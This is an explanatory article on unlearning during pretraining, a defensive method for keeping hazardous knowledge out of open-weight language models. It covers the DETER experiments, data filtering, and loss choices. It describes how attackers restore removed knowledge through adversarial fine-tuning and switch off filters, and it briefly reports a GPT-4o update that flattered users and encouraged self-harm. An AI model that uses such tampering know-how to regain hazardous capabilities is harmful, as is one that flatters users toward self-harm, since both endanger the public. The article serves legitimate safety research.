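# Unlearning during pretraining to keep hazardous knowledge out of open-weight language models

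## Why unlearn during pretraining instead of afterwards

Unlearning during pretraining is a proposed method for building a language model that lacks chosen knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and still lacks it after other people modify the model. Developers usually try to remove knowledge after a model's main training has finished. Under this proposal, they would instead try to keep the knowledge from forming properly during that training. In the most direct test so far, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a series of small models this way, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

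A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually follows, the loss at that position is −log p, which is zero for a perfect prediction and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The model learns chemistry or medicine because that knowledge makes text about those subjects easier to predict. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure after pretraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

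### Open weights and fine-tuning by strangers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once the parameters are released, most of the safeguards that companies put around the models they host themselves stop working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that users can switch off any filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs, since they control the machine it runs on, and that the developer can neither watch for misuse nor recall the model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

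The only remaining protection is in the weights themselves, and users can change those too. In adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model further to give it the missing knowledge, much as the developer trained it in pretraining. This takes some text from the forbidden field and a modest amount of computing. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack harder. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps, or tokens of text, an attacker needs to restore the knowledge.

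### What unlearning does after pretraining

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines machine unlearning as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress specific types of knowledge". It was first used mostly for privacy, to remove a person's data from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Forgetting and suppressing are very different once an attacker has the weights, and that difference causes much of the trouble with unlearning.

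When unlearning is used for safety, the developer chooses a target domain, which is the field of knowledge the model should lack. The developer then gathers a forget set of documents from that field for the unlearning updates to train against. Retained capabilities are everything the model is supposed to keep. The hardest to protect are those in fields close to the target, as biology is to medicine, because the two fields share facts and vocabulary.

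The simplest unlearning loss is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the usual loss to lower the probability of the tokens in the forget set. Variants such as GradDiff and NPO add a term that ties the model to its performance on other text, or to a reference copy of itself. RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the post-training method that researchers most often use as a baseline when they test tamper resistance. It changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and that later layers use to make predictions. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to move its representations of target-domain text toward a random vector while keeping its representations of other text unchanged. The later layers then receive something close to noise on target-domain text and can no longer predict it well.

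Unlearning after pretraining works if judged by the model's outputs, but fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog both cite 2024 experiments by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that showed this. Deeb and Roger chose sets of facts where knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the information from the weights, accuracy on the remaining facts should have stayed low. For facts learned in pretraining, no technique came close to halving that accuracy. The one exception was a set of invented birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning, which unlearning did seem to remove. This is a single dataset, but it hints that knowledge learned in pretraining is harder to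 remove than knowledge added later.

Later work has mostly confirmed that safeguards added after pretraining are easy to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers consistently undo the best fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards within dozens of training steps. Papers that introduce a new defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, including those designed for tamper resistance. The few that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

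Glarou and Jaggi saw the same pattern when they applied RMU to a model of 1,030 million parameters pretrained with most medical documents left out. Before any attack, RMU looked very effective: the model's loss on correct answers to medical questions was 4.69 higher than an ordinary model's, compared with 1.27 higher without RMU. But an attacker needed to fine-tune the RMU model on only 0.15 million tokens of medical text before it predicted such text as well as the ordinary model, compared with 0.10 million tokens without RMU. RMU therefore accounted for most of the increase in loss but added almost no protection against fine-tuning.

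### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

The usual reason for unlearning during pretraining is that unlearning afterwards hides knowledge but leaves it in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* argues that ordinary safety training has the same problem, because it changes the weights very little and leaves in dangerous knowledge that a clever prompt, or even innocent fine-tuning, can bring back.

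The cleanest evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse even an idealized form of unlearning. The researchers trained one model on both wanted and unwanted material, for instance English and Korean text, with Korean as the thing to forget. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the wanted material alone, so it never learned Korean. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two were nearly indistinguishable. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights to copy the oracle in the same way.

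All these models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. When the researchers fine-tuned them on it, the model that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the oracle and the fresh copy learned it slowly, at about the same rate. The models' behaviour before fine-tuning could not explain the gap because it was the same, but their weights had different histories.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account written by one member of the team some months after the paper, argues that a network builds structure that helps with prediction, and that this structure serves many behaviours at once rather than holding each capability separately. Unlearning cuts the link between a question and the structure that would answer it, and restoring that link by fine-tuning is easier than building anything new. On this view, the robust options are never to learn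 the capability, or to damage the network so heavily that the structure is gone and then rebuild what was worth keeping. The essay also states a suspicion that no method of removing a capability after pretraining will ever be both robust and light on compute. The experiments are consistent with this, but there is no formal argument for it.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) gives a second explanation, which is that the unlearning loss does not account for the attacker's first training step. If the developer releases weights θ, the attacker computes g, the gradient of the loss on their own forbidden text, and one step of size η changes the weights to θ − ηg. Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all control what the model does at θ, but none has a term for what it does at θ − ηg, where the attacker will be using it. A model can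 therefore score perfectly on the unlearning objective and still recover the forbidden knowledge after one small gradient step.

Removing concepts after training can also damage image generators. *Pristine Models* (2026) compared methods that remove unsafe concepts from a finished image model with an approach that isolates those concepts during pretraining. Once a concept had become entangled with useful ones, removing it more aggressively did more damage to what the model was supposed to keep. The paper still sees a role for removal after training, since a developer may learn only later that a concept needs restricting. Post-training methods for language models are also still improving, and *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* proposes one that it reports clearly beats earlier ones. But when a developer can name a danger in advance, the evidence gives good reason to act before the model acquires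 the knowledge.

### Learn it, ignore it or train against it

Suppose the developer has a way of recognising harmful tokens in the pretraining text. There are three things that training can do with one.

| Treatment of the token | Loss at that position | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Learn it | −log p | Raises the token's probability |
| Ignore it | 0 | None from this token |
| Train against it | +log p | Lowers the token's probability |

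Filtering removes target-domain documents or tokens from the pretraining text and involves no unlearning update. It has resisted fine-tuning much better than post-training unlearning has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text on biology topics with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and reports that the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found filtering ten times more robust to such attacks than a state-of-the-art unlearning method. Anthropic has also worked on filtering its pretraining data with a classifier, because it is hard to remove information completely after pretraining without impairing other abilities.

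A model can still learn about the subject when the loss on harmful tokens is set to zero, because classifiers miss documents and a lot of medicine appears in text that is mainly about something else. Glarou and Jaggi add that filtering gives the model no signal about how to behave on the target domain. Its behavior there is a side effect of training on the rest of the data. The developer also throws away the removed documents, even though they are already sorted by how strongly they belong to the target domain.

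An early suggestion to use unlearning during pretraining appeared in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Lee and colleagues had posted a summary of their paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, there on 13 June 2025. The paper proposes training a fresh network on the outputs of an unlearned one. Fabien Roger, who co-authored the 2024 experiments, questioned how far this differed from filtering. He suggested that an RMU model behaves roughly like a rule that outputs noise when the text looks harmful and carries on as normal otherwise, so copying it amounts to filtering with a hidden classifier. If teaching a model to predict harmful text badly had some extra benefit, he argued, developers could get it directly. He wrote that using unlearning techniques during pretraining "might be a really powerful technique".

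When a member of the paper's team asked what he meant, he described the approach in the last two rows of the table, which is to reverse the sign of the loss on harmful tokens instead of setting it to zero, as filtering would. Another participant vaguely remembered that someone had tried this and that it "was found to disrupt overall capabilities" or made learning harder, but didn't have a reference. No one in the exchange presented an experiment that tested this.

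Casper and colleagues made a similar suggestion in their survey of open problems. After listing many designs for tamper-resistant unlearning that had disappointed, they noted the successes of filtering and suggested that running tamper-resistance algorithms for a long time, or during pretraining, might give stronger protection. This idea covers more methods than reversing the loss, and it too was proposed as something to try.

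### Why it might not work

The hypothesis behind unlearning during pretraining is that a model trained against a subject from early on will later learn it more slowly than a model that was never trained on it. There are decent reasons to doubt this.

Never having trained on a subject is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because a model can learn the subject quickly if it already has the grammar, general vocabulary and reasoning habits it requires. In the same discussion, a member of the *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* team said that even their oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached 50% performance on arithmetic under attack. The attack took 500 training steps and two million tokens, at the best of nine learning rates. In the medical experiments, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough for the filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters.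 If an attack is this easy when the knowledge is absent, it isn't obvious what more unlearning could remove.

The objection about the attacker's gradient also applies to unlearning during pretraining. At either stage, a reversed loss depends on the model's current weights and does not reward slow relearning, so any resistance to relearning has to be a by-product.

The network might also respond to suppression as it does to RMU, with a shallow change that spoils its output on medical text but leaves the underlying knowledge intact. This seems most likely if medical documents stay in the ordinary training stream, because some updates then reinforce medical knowledge while others suppress it. Glarou and Jaggi raise the possibility that a larger model may have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep the knowledge, which is one reason they filter the data first and then add suppression.

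Two arguments favour suppression during pretraining, though neither is conclusive. First, suppression can counteract what the model learns from medical text that the filter missed, so the model may end up knowing less than it would with filtering alone. Second, suppression that alternates with ordinary learning throughout pretraining could affect how the network's internal organisation forms, so that the rest of the model's knowledge develops without convenient connections to the missing knowledge. RMU, by contrast, is applied after that organisation is in place and can be undone without disturbing it. This second argument is conjecture. Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work whether suppressed models hold less residual knowledge or arrange their representations differently.

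One result does call for an explanation like this. At the largest model size tested, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to overcome filtering with suppression as to overcome filtering alone. The suppression used plain gradient ascent, which has a reputation for badly damaging a model's general abilities when developers apply it after pretraining.

### The design of the DETER experiments

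Glarou and Jaggi call their method suppression during pretraining. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, from scratch with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model was trained on a little over 2 billion tokens, and the largest on about 20 billion, using five graphics processors. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

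A classifier ranks the documents by medical content, and the highest-ranking ones are removed from the pretraining data. Some of the removed documents become the forget set. The model is then pretrained on the remaining documents, and at regular intervals the optimizer takes a suppression step, which is a single gradient ascent update on the forget set.

For comparison, the researchers trained a baseline model on the unfiltered text and a second model on the filtered text with no suppression. They made a third by applying RMU to the second after pretraining, using as many target-domain tokens as suppression had used. They trained a fourth on text from which they had removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents.

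The researchers attack each model by fine-tuning it on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They measure resistance mainly by tokens to parity, the amount of this text the attacker must train on before the model predicts held-out PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model does. They weigh this resistance against damage to the model's other abilities, which they track through general loss (the prediction error on held-out text outside the target domain) and performance in biology and on a range of academic questions.

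Medicine was a practical choice, which Rathi and Radford had also made in earlier work. It depends heavily on factual knowledge, and even models this small learn enough of it to measure. On a harder or rarer subject, a small model might do so badly to begin with that nobody could tell whether suppression had changed anything. Medicine is also closely related to biology, so testing models on biology can show whether suppression affects knowledge beyond medicine.

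Medicine is an entire field with an enormous literature, while the knowledge that a developer worried about weapons would want to remove may be a small part of a field otherwise worth keeping. Casper and colleagues interpret the research on filtering as showing durable effects for whole domains of science or engineering, and weaker ones for niche topics within them. No one has tested whether suppression has the same limitation, and Glarou and Jaggi state that their experiments do not establish that the results carry over to hazardous capabilities, other domains or larger models.

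## Choosing which text to remove and which to train against

A developer who combines filtering with suppression has to select text separately for the filter and the forget set. Using one list for both would be simpler, but the same mistake has different consequences in each. If the filter removes a harmless document, the model loses one of many sources on that subject. If the same document enters the forget set, the suppression steps push the model away from something it should keep. If the filter misses a medical document it should have removed, the problem is serious because the model still learns from it. Leaving that document out of the forget set probably matters less, because suppression depends more on having good examples than on having all of them.

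Glarou and Jaggi therefore remove a wide selection of documents from pretraining and train against a much narrower one.

### How DETER finds medical documents

The selection starts from a written definition of medical text. A document counts if it is about symptoms, diagnoses or treatments, drug research, medical devices, human anatomy, neurology, medical genetics, or virology, immunology and disease in humans. The definition excludes psychiatry and psychology, public health and epidemiology, pregnancy, healthcare policy, wellness, and general biology and chemistry. Any such boundary is somewhat arbitrary. For example, an article on how a vaccine primes the immune system would count as medical, while one on how vaccination slows an epidemic probably would not.

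The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct applied this definition to 50,000 random documents from FineWeb-Edu. It classified each document as medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology or other, based on its subject rather than its vocabulary. The model answered five times per document, and the majority answer became the label.

The researchers also labelled 300 documents by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision, P, is the share of selected documents that are medical, and recall, R, is the share of medical documents that are selected. F1 reaches 1 only when both P and R are 1.

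Labelling billions of tokens this way would be expensive, so the 50,000 labels serve to train and test a much cheaper classifier. An existing embedding model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each chunk of a document into a list of numbers, and averaging the chunks gives one list, e, for the whole document. Logistic regression then computes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

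Training fits only the weights w and the constant b. On held-out documents, the classifier had an F1 of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC means that a randomly chosen medical document scores higher than a randomly chosen non-medical one 98% of the time. The F1 is lower because most of the corpus is not medical, so even a small fraction of non-medical documents scoring too high reduces precision. Both figures measure agreement with the language model's labels, which are imperfect.

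### A wide cut and a narrow cut

At the threshold that gives the best F1, 15% of medical documents would stay in the pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi go much further down the ranking, removing the highest-scoring documents until they have cut 20% of the corpus's tokens. The forget set is the documents at the top of the same ranking that make up the first 5% of tokens.

| | Removed from pretraining | Forget set |
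|---|---|---|
| Share of corpus tokens | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Medical share of the corpus this implies | 9.1% | 9.2% |

The last row is calculated from the other three. If a cut takes a share s of the corpus with precision P, the medical text in it makes up sP of the corpus. That is a fraction R of all the medical text, so medical text makes up sP/R of the corpus. This comes to roughly 9% for both cuts, so about 11 of the 20 percentage points that the filter removes are not medical.

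The cuts are measured in tokens but precision and recall are measured in documents, so this arithmetic works only if medical documents are about as long as the rest. A separate classifier that labels individual tokens gives some reassurance, since it marks 9.2% of the corpus as medical at the threshold that maximizes its F1.

On the same assumption, the largest model's training set of about 20 billion tokens would still have included roughly 20 million tokens from medical documents that the filter missed, or about 300 million at the threshold with the best F1. Nearly half of the medical documents fall between the two thresholds. The filter removes them and no suppression step uses them, so the model never trains on them.

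### Missed documents and wrongly chosen ones

The forget set is a subset of the removed documents, so it never includes a medical document that the filter misses. Suppression can counteract what the model learns from that document only if the effect carries over from other medical text. Some of the effect does carry over. After suppression on web documents alone, the models were also worse at predicting PubMed articles and the correct answers to medical exam questions.

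Filtering can become less effective if it misses even a small amount of the target text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. With filtering alone, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once a few Spanish stories got past the filter. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might be even more sensitive to missed text. Casper and colleagues leave open whether such models need more extensive filtering.

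Removing more text reduces leaks, but sometimes the gain is small compared with the loss of performance on neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues also filtered biology out of Wikipedia before training models of 254 million parameters. One filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Restoring the biology knowledge took 85 million tokens of biology text after the narrower filter and 92 million after the stricter one. On the neighbouring subjects, the strictly filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 67% less compute, compared with 7% less for the narrower filter.

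*Deep Ignorance* faced a similar choice with a closer stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and deliberately removed too much. Its strong filter dropped any document containing at least two of 6,178 biological terms, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents. On the project's test documents, the filter had 98% recall and 44% precision, almost the same as DETER's wide cut. *Deep Ignorance* also tested a version in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

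| Model | Average on bioweapons-related questions | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keyword filter | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter with classifier review | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The narrower filter kept nearly all of the effect on the bioweapons-related questions. These scores predate any fine-tuning attack, so they don't show which filter makes a model more resistant to tampering. Glarou and Jaggi kept their own filter at 20% in every suppression experiment that used one, and it is not known whether suppression would have worked about as well, with fewer drawbacks, at 10%.

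Wrongly chosen documents are a greater concern in the forget set, because the suppression steps train the model against them. At a precision of 0.94, about 6% of the documents in the forget set are not medical. If the developer used everything the filter removed as the forget set, more than half of the suppression would apply to text the model is supposed to keep.

If the target were rarer, much more of the forget set would be harmless text. DETER's narrow cut wrongly selects about 0.33% of the non-medical text, which is tolerable when 9% of the corpus is medical. If the target made up only 0.1% of the corpus and a classifier made errors at the same rates, the forget set would contain target text equal to 0.05% of the corpus and harmless text equal to 0.33%, so about seven in every eight documents would be harmless. A higher threshold would improve precision but leave fewer documents to train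 against. The 44% precision in *Deep Ignorance* would also be lower on ordinary web text, because more than a third of the test documents were about the target topic, a far larger share than on the web.

### Suppression without a filter

A wide filter discards so much harmless text that a developer might want to skip it and rely on suppression alone. Glarou and Jaggi tested this option at their smallest model size, 113 million parameters. They pretrained some models on the full corpus and others on the filtered corpus, adding suppression at several strengths to each. Suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning even without a filter, but combining it with filtering gave considerably more resistance for the same rise in general loss. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

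The two parts of training conflict because a step that improves the model on ordinary text can also improve it on medicine. Let g be the gradient of the ordinary loss on a batch of pretraining text, and m the gradient of the same loss on medical text. An ordinary training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, which changes the medical loss by approximately −η(m·g). The step therefore undoes some of the forgetting if m·g is positive and adds to it if m·g is negative. Medical documents in the ordinary batch increase m·g because their gradient tends to point in much the same direction as m. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), which studies unlearning after pretraining, uses this kind of dot product to measure how hard it is to forget one thing while keeping another.

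This experiment used one suppression step for every 20 ordinary steps. If 9% of the unfiltered text is medical, those 20 steps include the equivalent of 1.8 batches of medical text, which teach the model the same knowledge that the one suppression batch is meant to remove. After filtering, they include about 0.02 batches. Stronger suppression can partly compensate for the extra medical text, but it also risks more damage to everything else the model has learned.

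Suppression in this comparison began only after 60% of pretraining, when the unfiltered models had already learned a good deal of medicine. The test is therefore closer to unlearning in a partly trained model than to preventing knowledge from forming, and suppression from the first step might have produced different results. The researchers also did not repeat the test on larger models, where the extra capacity could make filtering more important.

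### Whole documents or only medical tokens

Even a clearly medical document contains many non-medical words. In a sample resembling the forget set, about 71% of tokens counted as medical. Gradient ascent on the whole document also lowers the probability of the other 29%, including words the model has to predict in any kind of text.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to suppress structural tokens. It defines the conflict of each token in the forget set as how far suppressing that token would move the model from its best performance on retained text. Conflict is low for tokens specific to the unwanted subject and high for structural tokens, which the model cannot forget without performing worse on retained text.

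Glarou and Jaggi compared whole-document suppression with two token-level versions, again using models with 113 million parameters and roughly equal general loss. One version suppressed every token that a classifier marked as medical, about 73% of the forget set. The other suppressed only the 20% of tokens with the highest medical scores.

Whole-document suppression gave the most resistance. With Muon, the optimizer from the main experiments, an attacker needed 3.05 times as much medical text as with filtering alone, compared with 2.43 and 2.94 times for the two token-level versions. With AdamW, a more common optimizer, the order was the same but the differences were smaller. The attacker needed 2.00 times as much text for whole documents, and 1.81 and 1.96 times as much for the token-level versions.

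The token-level versions spared biology slightly. The researchers measured this by dividing the rise in loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, by the rise in loss on PubMed articles, so a lower ratio means the damage is more concentrated on medicine. With Muon, the ratio was 1.11 for whole documents and 1.04 and 1.12 for the token-level versions, so only one of them did better. With AdamW, both did better, at 1.01 and 1.03 compared with 1.08. Every ratio is above 1, so in models this small the loss rose at least as much on biology abstracts as on medical articles. Filtering alone had a worse ratio, 1.29 with Muon and 1.41 with AdamW, although the losses themselves rose less.

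Somewhat surprisingly, suppressing whole documents did no more harm to general loss than suppressing selected tokens, possibly because almost every ordinary batch contains the common words that suppression disturbs, so the model relearns them quickly. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the token-level versions may have been less resistant partly because some tokens were mislabelled. They also expect token-level selection to be more useful in larger training runs. Those runs could use more suppression updates and draw on more of the removed text, where medical and harmless material are more mixed.

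### Choices that nobody has tested

Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the classifier's quality, the range of medical subfields in the forget set, or the source of its documents.

A better classifier is probably possible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports an F1 of 0.94 for its medical document classifier, though on different labels and test documents. But a higher F1 does not guarantee a better filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier on the test documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.96. When they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge. They suspect that their test documents,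 which a language model had written, were too unlike real pretraining text.

A document can also be about a subject without teaching it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges that its classifier detects medical knowledge, although the aim is to find text that improves a model's medical ability. The same problem affects the forget set, since a clearly medical document may not be especially useful to train against.

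Two studies of unlearning after pretraining suggest that the range of facts a forget set covers may matter more than which individual documents it contains. *GRACE* (2026) compared three ways of choosing examples from a forget set. For each unlearning algorithm, average forgetting scores differed by at most 0.012 on a scale with a maximum of 1.000. The choice had more effect on what the model retained. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) broadened the forget set to include facts from which a model could work out the unwanted ones. Both the original and broader sets had 236 examples. The broader set improved forgetting scores by 0.033 to 0.167 across five methods, but every method also did more damage to nearby knowledge.

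If suppression during pretraining behaves the same way, gaps in the forget set could leave some subfields less well protected. DETER's forget set contains about half of the medical documents, those with the highest scores, so it may underrepresent subfields that the classifier scores as less typical of medicine. An average loss over PubMed could hide such a weakness. The same classifier sorted the held-out web documents on which Glarou and Jaggi measured medical and general loss, so those two measures could share its errors. PubMed and the exam questions are a partial check, because the classifier was not used to choose them.

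## Choosing the loss that pushes the knowledge out

The main DETER experiments used gradient ascent for the suppression steps. In a smaller experiment, Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six alternatives. Two earlier studies used another loss, unlikelihood, during pretraining to make models less likely to produce unwanted text.

### Eight candidate losses

At each position in a text, a language model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all the others less likely.

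In the table, p is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next in the forget-set document, P is the model's full set of probabilities for the next token, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy H(P) = −Σ p_v log p_v measures how spread out the predictions are, and reaches its maximum, log V, when all tokens are equally likely. The divergence KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v) measures how far P is from another set of predictions, Q, and is zero when the two match.

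| Loss to be lowered | Formula | Effect on predictions for target-domain text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | Makes the observed token less likely, without limit |
| Truncated gradient ascent | max(log p, −log V) | The same, but stops once p falls below 1/V |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | Makes the observed token less likely, with a push that fades as p nears zero |
| Maximum entropy | log V − H(P) | Moves all tokens toward equal probability |
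| Local entropy | Average of (z_v − z̄)² over the K largest logits, where z̄ is the mean of all logits | Flattens the model's leading guesses |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | KL(P‖Q), where Q gives the observed token probability 1/V and keeps the other tokens in their current proportions | Moves only the observed token toward the level of a blind guess |
| Past-self distillation | KL(P‖P_early) | Moves predictions toward those of an early checkpoint of the same model |
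| Small-model distillation | KL(P‖P_small) | Moves predictions toward those of a smaller, weaker model |

Several of these losses come from work on unlearning after pretraining. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) proposed local entropy, a form of entropy maximization that saves compute by skipping thousands of tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. Glarou and Jaggi used it on the 5,000 largest logits. Uniform-target self-distillation comes from *Unilogit* (2025) and needs no second model, since the target is an edited copy of the model's own predictions. *BLADE* (2026) caps maximum entropy so that the loss stops changing the model once its predictions are uncertain enough. Without that cap, the loss keeps changing the model even when its predictions are already close to uniform.

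The last two losses in the table use a teacher, a second model whose weights stay fixed. For past-self distillation, the teacher was a copy of the model from 5% of the way through pretraining. At that stage a language model predicts mainly from how often tokens and short sequences occur, so its predictions about medical text are generic but not absurd. For small-model distillation, the teacher was a 61-million-parameter model trained on the filtered corpus.

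### One token, several pushes

Suppose a medical article reads "patients with type 2 diabetes often take metformin", and the model gives "metformin" a probability p of 0.01. The push on a token is how much one gradient step lowers its logit, before multiplying by the learning rate. For gradient ascent, the derivative of log p with respect to that logit is 1 − p, so the push is 0.99. For unlikelihood, the derivative of the loss is p, as *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows, so the push is 0.01.

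The formulas give the following pushes at other probabilities, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where a blind guess has a probability of 0.00002.

| Probability of the observed token | Gradient ascent | Truncated gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Uniform-target self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
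| 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00001 | About 0 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model already considers unlikely. Unlikelihood multiplies each token's gradient from gradient ascent by p/(1 − p), so it pushes hardest on tokens the model predicts with confidence. Maximum entropy treats the observed token like any other. Its downward push on the logit of any token v is p_v(log p_v + H), so if the entropy H at this position were 3, the logit of "metformin" would rise slightly.

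The probability that "metformin" loses goes to other tokens. Gradient ascent raises the logit of every other token by that token's current probability, so if the model gave "insulin" a probability of 0.30, its logit goes up by 0.30. Although the formula doesn't specify a replacement answer, in practice it strengthens the other answers that were already likely.

The absolute size of these pushes matters less than it might appear from the table, because optimizers such as AdamW divide each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. A loss with small gradients can therefore still move the weights a long way. How a loss distributes its push among tokens is probably more important. In a model trained on filtered text, many specifically medical words should already have low probabilities, and gradient ascent would push hard on them. Unlikelihood would put more of its push on words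 the model predicts easily, which in a medical article are often ordinary English.

### How gradient ascent wrecks a finished model

A loss whose gradient never fades is dangerous when nothing opposes it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with a simple classifier. Once the classifier has stopped predicting an unwanted label, the gradient for that example stays roughly constant in size, so each further step moves the output by about the same amount. The model keeps drifting because the loss has no minimum: log p, the log-probability of the unwanted label, can fall without limit.

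They saw the same thing in a language model trained on biographies of invented authors and then made to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent alone, forgetting briefly improved and then got worse, while the model's usefulness on other questions quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, compares the probability of a whole unwanted answer, π, with its probability under the original model, π_ref. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β), where β is a positive constant. When π is well below π_ref, the gradient becomes small, and they proved that the drift toward collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

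An earlier experiment shows that choosing a stopping point can be difficult. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) trained OPT-1.3B, an open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters, with gradient ascent on harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, but the model still responded offensively to harmful prompts. After about 1,000 batches, it responded to them with only blank space, but it could no longer answer harmless questions properly either. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer".

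A gentler loss can leave behind knowledge that fine-tuning brings back, which matters a great deal for open weights. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen post-training methods on Llama-3 models of three sizes, again using invented authors. Fine-tuning on just 20 of the forgotten examples brought back much of the rest of the supposedly forgotten material. The researchers measured how far the correct token's log-probability was above that of its strongest competitor. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, this margin stayed higher than in a model that had never trained on the forgotten material.

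Some losses push less as a token's probability falls, until they can no longer overcome the support that training on retained text gives to some of the same predictions. When Yin and colleagues added a term whose push does not fade in this way, the average overlap between the attacked models' answers and the forgotten ones fell from 0.41 to 0.18, though retained performance also fell somewhat. Fading can't be the full explanation, because RMU and GradDiff mostly stopped at the same point even though their push doesn't fade. For these methods, the paper assumes, rather than derives, that training on retained text holds the margin up. Gradient ascent alone got past the point where the others stopped, but it destroyed the model's usefulness within tens of steps.

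### Repair by ordinary pretraining

When gradient ascent is interleaved with ordinary training, the ordinary steps counteract it. Suppose a suppression step on a medical article also makes the word "because" much less likely in ordinary sentences. The ordinary loss, −log p, pushes up the logit of an observed token with a gradient of size 1 − p. If the probability of "because" has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is 0.99 the next time the word appears in a similar sentence. This correction is largest for tokens whose probability has fallen the lowest, and common words receive it in almost every batch. "Metformin" rarely appears in filtered text, so ordinary training does much less to restore its probability.

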